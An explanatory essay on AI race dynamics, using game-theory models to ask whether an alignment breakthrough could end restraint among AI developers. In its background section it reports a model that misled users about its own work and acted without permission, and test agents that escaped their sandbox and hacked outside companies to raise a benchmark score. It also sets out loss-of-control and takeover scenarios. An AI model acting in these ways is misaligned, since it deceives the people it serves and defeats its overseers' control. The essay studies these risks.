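# Why an AI race can follow a safety breakthrough

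## Background on alignment, races and pauses

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many of the people doing this work expect the competition to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of them also fear that such a system could escape its makers' control and do enormous damage, which gives them a reason to go slowly. A safety breakthrough, meaning a method that makes powerful AI much less dangerous or makes it look so, could remove that reason while leaving in place all the motives for getting ahead of rivals. Judging whether this would happen takes some knowledge of what AI safety research can deliver and some game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

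### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or operators intend. GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that the American company OpenAI planned to launch in October 2026, fell short of this. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help but did worse on tests of alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI did not intend either behavior, and it withheld the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont,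 2026).

Loss of control is a disaster in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. No such disaster has happened, but an incident in July 2026 suggests how one might begin. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents escaped their closed test environment, got onto the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The economic damage was minimal and no one was hurt. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, thinks the harm was small because the agents' capabilities were limited. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over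 the entire internet within six to twelve months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a loss of control, because the agents would be doing something no one had asked for and no one could switch them off. This is one executive's forecast, and nobody has measured anything of the kind.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that current systems already show, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Its own scheme has three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Fears strong enough to hold back a government or a large company are about the severe end of that range.

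Alignment in this sense means obedience, which is different from having good values. An aligned system can do great harm by faithfully carrying out harmful orders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, separates misuse from misalignment. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to write malware or design a biological weapon, and the system may work exactly as its designers intended. Misalignment is a system pursuing goals that people did not intend. If a government ordered a perfectly aligned system to write malware against a neighbour's power grid, the system would do it. A system with good values might refuse, and its operator would call the refusal a failure of alignment.

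Writers use "alignment" loosely. Grey and Segerie refer in one place to AI that conflicts with human values, whatever its developers intended, and in another to AI that departs from human intentions. The narrower meaning, following human intentions, is the useful one for questions about races, because a general or chief executive deciding whether to go ahead will first want to know whether the system will do as it is told.

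### Why rivals cut corners

A method for aligning AI improves safety only if developers use it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that even a practical solution doesn't guarantee that all developers will build safely, because being first may bring a large advantage and safety work takes time. The result can be a race, a contest in which each actor speeds up or takes more risk to be ahead of its rivals. When one company cuts corners, meaning it skips or shortens safety work to move faster, others feel pressure to do the same. As Grey and Segerie describe it, all of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions hardly change. Drug companies also compete hard but rarely race in this way, because regulators require extensive testing before a drug goes on sale, and a firm that skimps faces rejection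 and lawsuits. AI developers face much weaker regulatory and legal pressure.

Mathematical models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. The project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

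Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how bad a team thinks it is for its rival to win. It ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

To work out how much safety the teams would choose, Armstrong and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Driving on the right is an example, because no driver does better by switching to the left while everyone else keeps right. An equilibrium can persist even when it is bad for the people in it, because none of them can improve things alone.

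The simplest version of the model supposes that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with watching a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway in a share 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. While the gain is larger than the cost, teams go on trimming. They stop when the two are equal, at

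s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both settle at s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25. Had both chosen full safety, each would still have won half the races, with no disasters, and could have expected 0.5. Both would prefer that, and neither can get there alone.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to Δ below the leader's. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it stays behind, where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without giving the runner-up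 a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would double the safety level. Real leads are small. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

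There is also a middle version, in which each team knows only its own capability. With μ set to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
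| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too, but lowers it when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

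Bova and colleagues interpret a high value of the ceiling μ as a world in which firms give up a smaller part of their score to reach a given level of safety. Raising μ lowers the risk of disaster in every version of the model. With two teams, e = 1 and no information, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. Taken by itself, then, the model implies that a safety breakthrough would lower the risk if it reduced how much firms had to give up for safety. But every team in the model has to race, and chooses only how careful to be. The model explains why rivals cut corners once a race is on, while later models address whether they enter one.

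The model also assumes that teams choose only once, that they know exactly how likely a given level of safety is to prevent disaster, and that a disaster hurts them all equally. A company that overrated its own precautions, or expected to come through the disaster better than its rivals, would take more risk than these formulas suggest.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists have two standard games for situations in which people would gain by cooperating but may fail to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two cafés on the same street might both like to close on Sundays. If one closes, the other can open and take all the Sunday trade. If one opens, the other loses customers unless it opens too. So both open, share the same customers they would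 have had on other days, and never get a day off. A friendly agreement to close does not help much, because each owner gains by breaking it even when sure that the other will keep it. Both will stay closed only if something changes the payoffs, such as a fine for Sunday opening.

The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Two friends who arrange a game of tennis are in the same position. Both would most like to play, but each would rather stay at home than cross town and find the other absent. The stag hunt therefore has two equilibria, one in which both turn up and one in which neither does. Neither friend is tempted to cheat, since a friend who expects the other to come wants to come too. The match can still fail if either doubts the other will come, but a phone call may be enough to remove that doubt.

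Axios calls the position of the AI companies "the classic prisoner's dilemma": AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed, describes the same pressure not to slow down alone. But that pressure also exists in a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that all its rivals had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race ahead and win. In a stag hunt, it would stop as well because it expected winning to end in disaster for itself, so credible assurance that its rivals would stop could be enough to hold it back.

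### Restraint in December 2026

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI, whether developers agree on it, a government imposes it or a single company chooses it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full stop would be both infeasible and undesirable. Pacing is weaker than a pause because it lets capability keep advancing, but no faster than safety does. For Amodei, pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

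No state or firm is under a binding pause as of December 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September, is only "morally binding", in President Trump's phrase, and leaves the industry to police itself, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Some companies have restrained themselves in part. Besides withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI in September paused the training of its most advanced models and said that it would resume, Beaumont reported, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files and improve its alignment, according to Lotz. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model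 in research to make later ones more capable. Staff at both companies fear that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. These restraints mostly depend on conditions about safety, which a company would have met if it became convinced its models were safe. The argument about safety breakthroughs concerns what would end such restraint, and it applies only so far as the restraint rests on fear of an accident.

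## The argument, premise by premise

Suppose that the American and Chinese governments have both stopped work on superintelligence because each expects to lose control of whatever it builds. Researchers then publish a method that makes such systems do what their operators want. Each government can now hope to survive winning the race, and knows that the other can hope for the same. The pseudonymous forum writer xarkn argues in *xarkn's Shortform* that solving alignment without cooperation "removes the shared existential risk that was the primary brake on racing" (an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival). xarkn concludes that cooperation should come before alignment.

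That short statement contains several separate claims, and the argument is only as good as the weakest of them. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Restraint holds because each actor fears a disaster that would hit itself.
2. A safety breakthrough lowers the danger that actors perceive.
3. The gain from being first stays the same or grows.
4. Nothing else holds restraint in place.
5. The new race is dangerous in its own right.

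The word "itself" matters in premise 1 because a government that expected a disaster to fall only on other people might regret it, but would have less reason to stop. Premise 2 is about belief, so a method that merely looked sound could restart the race, and a real improvement that nobody trusted would change nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the true danger is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that apparent success at alignment could make governments and companies complacent.

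Premise 4 rules out treaties, inspectors and public opposition, any of which might keep a pause going after the fear had gone. Premise 5 is needed because a race to build obedient machines could in principle be harmless. The race would cause harm if, for instance, a state about to lose went to war to avoid losing.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

People can draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises. The weakest is that the pressure to race returns. Actors who had a selfish reason to stay out of the race now have a selfish reason to join, though they may still resist it.

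A bolder conclusion is that the race cancels part of the safety gain. For example, a method might cut the chance of a disaster from 20% to 2% if everyone went on behaving as before. If companies respond by hurrying and skipping tests, the chance might end up at 8% instead. A third of the improvement would be lost, but the world would still be much safer than it was.

The strongest conclusion is that total danger rises. In that case the chance ends up above 20%, and everyone would have been safer without the method. Total danger includes harms not caused by disobedient machines, such as a war over who gets to build them, so it could rise even if the risk of losing control fell almost to zero. This conclusion needs by far the most evidence. Proof that executives feel tempted to speed up would show only that the pressure is back.

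### A game with two actors

A small game shows how a pause can collapse when racing becomes safer. Two rival states each choose to pause or race, a choice the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model did not have. The payoffs are round numbers that are not based on data, so only the pattern matters.

If both states pause, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gets far ahead. If at least one state races, there is also a probability p of a disaster, in which both states get −10.

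Consider a state whose rival has paused. If it races, it gets 6 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, so it can expect

6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p.

If one side pauses, the other gets 3 by pausing too and can expect 6 − 16p by racing. A mutual pause is therefore stable only if 6 − 16p is no more than 3, which means that p must be at least 3/16, or 18.75%. The table gives the expected payoffs at three levels of danger.

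| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause while the rival races | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 2.8 | −0.4 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 3 | 4.4 | 0.8 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1% | 3 | 5.84 | 1.88 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, the game is a stag hunt. Neither state wants to race if the other has stopped, so a pause can hold, and while it holds there is no risk of disaster. At 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and face a 10% risk. Halving the danger of racing has therefore raised the risk they face from zero, under the pause, to 10%. At 1%, both would still race, and their risk would be slightly higher than under the pause.

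Racing by both states is also an equilibrium in every row of the table. Against a rival that is already racing, a state can expect 2 − 12p if it races and −10p if it pauses, so racing is better at any p below 100%. Even at 20%, then, the two states might be stuck in a race that neither wants. In that case the breakthrough would benefit both, since cutting p from 20% to 1% would lower the risk they already run by 19 percentage points and raise each state's payoff from −0.4 to 1.88.

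Whether total danger rises therefore depends on what would have happened without the breakthrough. Let h be the chance that the states would have paused at p = 20%. The risk without the breakthrough is then 20% × (1 − h). A breakthrough that lowers p to 10% makes the world more dangerous only if h is above 50%. If it lowers p to 1%, h has to be above 95%. In this game, a mediocre breakthrough is more worrying than a very good one, and either is worrying only if the states had a serious chance of pausing without it.

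A state that breaks the pause stands to gain 3 (from 3 to 6) and to lose 13 (from 3 to −10), so the threshold is 3/(3 + 13), or 18.75%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar game in which the status quo counts as zero. The threshold there is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay argues that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible at modest levels of risk. The same arithmetic also shows how far a breakthrough would have to lower the risk to break such an agreement. At a 2% risk, a leader who thought human extinction 99 times as bad as victory was good would keep to the pause, but one who thought it nine times as bad would not.

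### Is fear of disaster the brake?

There is a strong theoretical case for Premise 1, since racing to build something uncontrollable seems to defeat the racer's own purpose. Katzke and Futerman make this case in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used that claim in 2024 to argue that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states are rational and care above all about their own survival.

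If the assumption of decisive advantage is true, loss of control would be worse, because a system that could overpower every foreign army could overpower its builder's army too. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, steal the work or attack before anyone pulled far enough ahead. A sudden leap leaves researchers little time to find out whether their methods of control still work, and racing makes this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control.

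Katzke and Futerman name two other dangers. A rival might attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of a working superintelligence could seize power at home. Taking all the dangers into account, they give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

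They argue that in such a game even very imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement, because restraint is so much better than a race. How imperfect they can be depends on the danger. In the two-actor game above, suppose a state thinks its rival will pause with probability q. When p is 50%, pausing is the better choice if q is above 17%. When p is 20%, q has to be above 89%. So a breakthrough that reduced p from 50% to 20% would leave the pause stable in theory, but the states would need to trust each other far more to keep it. A state needs to be surer that its rival has stopped the more it fears being left behind.

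Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state races despite the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which will end in either loss of control or Chinese domination, outcomes it considers equally bad. It therefore goes ahead, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is better than a 20% chance. If it had put its own chance of losing control at 30%, it would have stopped for the same reason. The decision combines premises 1 and 2, and it depends on how dangerous a state's own AI is compared with its rival's.

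Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a stag hunt by a different route. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change its payoffs one at a time:

| Step | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the rival races |
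|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They ask readers to focus on the order of the numbers, not their size. The second row adds the risks of a race, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone still has a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. The game changes only when the prize shrinks and cooperation becomes worth more. One reason is that they count the harm of a catastrophe only when both sides race, although a lone racer could also lose control.

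Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count five catastrophic risks in building AGI, and alignment by itself would eliminate one of them. The others include misuse and a war to stop a rival from finishing. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because they think no state is ever in that situation, since each state's actions affect the other's.

These papers give rivals several good reasons to fear a race, which is a problem for premise 1. A government that accepted all of them would still have reason to hold back after an alignment breakthrough, because a rival might bomb its data centres or a general might use its AI to stage a coup. The argument therefore depends on the narrower claim that fear of losing control is what drives governments' decisions.

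Two studies from RAND, an American policy research organisation, bear on that claim without settling it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model in which countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are larger, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root adds shared dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. An alignment breakthrough would remove the danger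 of misalignment but leave the others.

The evidence from 2026 is just as mixed. Axios reported that the companies' calls for restraint followed alarming incidents. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades, and in June the company became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the escape the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But a model that is good at finding security flaws is dangerous in the hands of a criminal even if it obeys perfectly. Altman said he wanted to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, and society would need that time even if the systems were aligned.

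Formal proposals for a halt also include conditions beyond alignment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances until AI can be developed without certain risks, including misuse and geopolitical instability as well as human extinction caused by misaligned AI.

A blunter objection to premise 1 is that the leading actors know about the danger and are racing anyway. If fear isn't holding them back, a safety breakthrough can't speed them up by reducing it. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and both run companies at the frontier. On this view, the companies race for money, for national security or because they like building things, and a discovery about alignment wouldn't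 make much difference to that.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why people would race despite such a danger. Some policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Others may think defeat is just as bad as disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote three writers on AI strategy, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Developers also disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Decision-makers may also have a personal motive. One reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that a decision-maker might see superintelligence as the difference between dying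 of old age and living more or less forever. To that person, even a high risk might seem worth taking.

The objection holds for people who do not believe in the danger or who would accept almost any risk to win. It is weaker for everyone else, because frightened people who did not trust each other would also race. In the two-actor game, two states that race at p = 20% would both rather have paused. An observer cannot tell from the race whether they are afraid. Knowing what each would do if the other verifiably stopped would be more informative, but nobody has tested this.

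Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. This is weak evidence for premise 1, however, since a government may stay out of a race because it doubts the prize exists rather than because it fears the danger. The best evidence for the premise is the partial restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic, which a convincing breakthrough would probably end. Where a race is already under way despite the danger, the breakthrough would mainly make it safer.

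### What winning is worth

Premise 3 seems easy to accept, because a method of controlling AI does not obviously make winning the race less valuable and may well make it more valuable. A winner can use only an AI that obeys, so an unreliable AI can be nearly worthless to its owner even if it never causes a disaster. For example, a government would not hand its air defences to a system that might ignore orders, and a bank would not let such a system move money.

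Suppose better alignment raises the lone racer's prize in the two-actor game from 6 to 8. The expected payoff from racing against a paused state becomes 8 − 18p, and the threshold for a stable pause rises from 18.75% to 27.8%. At p = 20%, a pause could have held before but no longer can, even though racing is as dangerous as it was. If the breakthrough also reduces p to 10%, the lone racer's expected payoff is 6.2, more than twice the payoff from a mutual pause.

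Aschenbrenner makes a related argument from the perspective of those who want to win the race. He thinks society cares so much about safety that alignment could become the bottleneck in deploying AGI. Boards, regulators, employees and the press would not let a company release a system that many experts believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as no drug regulator would approve a medicine with such a risk. He expects the public reaction to be clumsy but intense, as it was in the first weeks of the covid pandemic. Even without fears of extinction, a company would struggle to deploy a system across the economy if it could not stop the system from breaking the law. He concludes that someone who cares only about beating China should spend much more on alignment and look for a solution so clear that nearly everyone agrees it works.

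Aschenbrenner means this as encouragement, and it is partly encouraging, because competition pushes money towards safety research as long as doubts about safety block deployment. But if he is right, competitors value a solution because it lets them deploy, and once they have it, they go back to competing on speed.

Roussel and colleagues calculate how the winner's advantage affects a pause. In their model two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racer wins. A safe winner gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1 and as much as the winner when W = 0. Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the model's uncertainty setting is 0.1, so a small lead matters a lot. With W = 1, their formula makes a mutual pause stable only if the harm from a disaster would be at least 1.6 times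 the value of a safe win. If W falls to 0.7, the figure drops to about 0.8. A modest change in the winner's advantage can therefore roughly halve how bad a disaster has to be to keep both states from racing. They also find cases in which the leading state would pause and the one behind would not, because only the leader can be careful and still expect to win.

Critics of racing doubt that the prize is so large. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published an argument that military technologies have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI will spread even faster. The contest between the United States and China would then have no finish line, and a temporary lead would bring little benefit, unless the leader used it to disable its rival permanently.

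Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that dominating a rival might require a lead of many steps in capability, since each step gives only a small advantage. A rival could stay close by stealing the leader's models, which current security cannot stop a well-resourced state from doing, or by sabotaging the leader's data centres. They say an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, might produce a big enough lead, but would also make loss of control more likely. If control were lost, no human would dominate anyone. An alignment breakthrough would remove this last reason to doubt that the leader could achieve dominance.

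A pause would be more stable if the prize were smaller. If the lone racer in the two-actor game got 4 instead of 6, a mutual pause would be stable at any p above 7.1%, and a breakthrough that cut the danger from 20% to 10% would not end it. If the lone racer got 3 or less, no breakthrough could end the pause, because racing against a paused rival would never be better than pausing too. Premise 3 therefore isn't quite enough. The gain from being first has to be large as well as lasting, or at least the people in charge have to think it is. Some of them do. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

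### Moral hazard and faster AI

One familiar complaint about safety measures that resembles this argument is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will pay for the damage. A driver whose insurer covers every scratch has less reason to park carefully, and the usual remedy is to make the driver pay part of the bill. That remedy wouldn't stop the states in the two-actor game from racing, because each already bears its whole loss. A disaster leaves each state with −10 instead of 3, a loss of 13 points that no insurer shares, and they still race at p = 10%. A state that races ignores the harm it might do to its rival, but it takes the risk to itself because that risk has become smaller, not because someone else will bear its loss.

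The other complaint is that safety research speeds up AI capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product, which brings in money and customers for the next model. This complaint is about research's effect on the technology, and one could respond by choosing safety projects that do not improve performance. But that would not stop rivals from racing once they believed racing had become safe. In the two-actor game, a method that left every model exactly as capable as before, and only reduced the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, would still end the pause. The complaint about capabilities overlaps with the concern about racing where obedience makes AI more useful and so raises the prize for winning.

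## Risk compensation and how large it is

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as when a skier buys a helmet and then tries steeper slopes. The offset is the percentage of the safety gain that the extra risk cancels. If a new type of brake would save 100 lives a year with driving habits unchanged, but people drive faster and it saves only 70, the offset is 30%. At 100% the brake saves no lives overall, and above 100% more people die than before.

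The strongest conclusion from the argument about safety breakthroughs, that total danger rises, therefore requires an offset above 100%.

### A model in which safety backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the offset can exceed 100%. Two rival states compete to be the first to use a powerful new technology, such as a weapon run by AI. Success would bring a decisive military or political advantage, but a failed attempt could cause a disaster for both states, such as an accidental nuclear war. The paper is a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and researchers were still citing it in that form in 2026.

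Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, which its rival can see. In every round, both states decide at the same time whether to use the technology and which version to use. A state at level 1 can wait or use a weak version, which is the best it can build but which it understands poorly. A state at level 2 can wait, use the weak version, which it now understands well, or use the most capable version it can build. The more capable version gives it a better chance of winning but also a higher chance of causing a disaster, which is the safety-performance tradeoff. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. At the end of each round, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

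Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. As in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, e stands for enmity. Here it lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

In one worked example, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard starts at level 1. The leader's weaker version has a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Its most capable version achieves nothing only 5% of the time. Otherwise it either wins or causes a disaster, and Stafford and colleagues vary the chance of disaster. The laggard's best version has the same chance of causing a disaster but achieves nothing half the time. Each state has a 25% chance per round of moving up a level. If both act in the same round, the state with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn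 only if the first attempt achieves nothing. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order.

The states' behaviour changes at two thresholds. When the most capable version has a disaster risk above about 20%, neither state uses it. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only when they are level with each other. Below about 17%, both always use the best version they have. These settings also determine the chance that the race as a whole ends in disaster:

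| Disaster risk of the most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait while one is ahead, and use the weaker version when level | 3.7% |
| 19% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; both use the most capable version when level | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both always use the best version they have | 17.1% |
| 10% | Both always use the best version they have | 10.7% |
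| 5% | Both always use the best version they have | 5.3% |

Cutting the danger of the most capable version from 25% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more than four times as likely. These figures are also best cases, because Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous equilibrium when the model has several.

To find the upper threshold, suppose the states are level and the rival is using the weaker version. A state that does the same has an expected payoff of about −0.22, mostly because it may well lose. If it switches to the most capable version, it goes first and almost always settles the race at once, so its expected payoff is about −0.01 minus the chance of disaster. Switching becomes worthwhile when that chance falls to about 21%.

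Making the most capable version safer makes each use of it less likely to end in disaster, but it also makes the states more willing to use it. When its risk of disaster is 25%, neither state uses it, so a slight improvement prevents no disasters, and a larger one tempts the states to switch to it. Once both states always use the best version they have, they can't switch to anything riskier, so every further improvement lowers total risk. In this example, though, total risk never falls back to 3.7%. Even if the most capable version becomes as safe as the weaker one, at 5%, the race still ends in disaster 5.3% of the time.

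With higher enmity, safety improvements start to help sooner. If enmity is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the states always use their best versions whenever the danger is below about 30%. Cutting the danger from 25% to 15% then lowers the total risk from 27% to 16%, whereas with enmity at 0.3 the same cut raises it from 3.7% to 16%. Bitter rivals were already taking the biggest risks they could, so a safety improvement could not make them more reckless. Still, raising enmity in the model never lowers the total risk and often raises it.

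The paradox concerns partial solutions. A state that reaches level 3 cannot cause a disaster, and once either state gets there, the race ends with a winner and no accident. The model therefore gives no reason to fear an alignment breakthrough that amounts to full mastery. The danger comes when a method is good enough that a state chooses to use its most powerful system, but not good enough to make that system safe. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which even level 3 carries some danger, and total risk still rose at first and then fell as the technology became more dangerous to use. They found the same pattern with more than two states, and when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it.

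They proved the result for two level states, within certain ranges of the settings. For a leader and a laggard, they relied on numerical calculations over a wide range of settings. The model also keeps the pace of research fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their own speed.

Stafford and colleagues apply their result to fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers had held back from fielding them for fear that, without a human supervisor, they might kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough, even if they were still quite dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the danger substantially. Researchers could also try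 to make a less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it.

### Gradual choices and sudden ones

A closely related model makes a full reversal look less likely. The same three researchers built it with Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu, and a group called Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web tool. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a breakthrough that lets companies align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance. A company can keep the same performance and gain safety, or use the breakthrough to build a more capable and riskier system. Competition pushes companies towards more capable systems, so the ones they deploy may end up just as risky as before, which would be an offset of 100%.

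For risk compensation to exceed 100% in this model, the safety improvement must also work at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical formula must determine who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and a reversal "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the sister model, a safety improvement always helps if companies care so little about safety that they already push performance as far as they practically can, because they have no room to take more risk. This matches the high-enmity case in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

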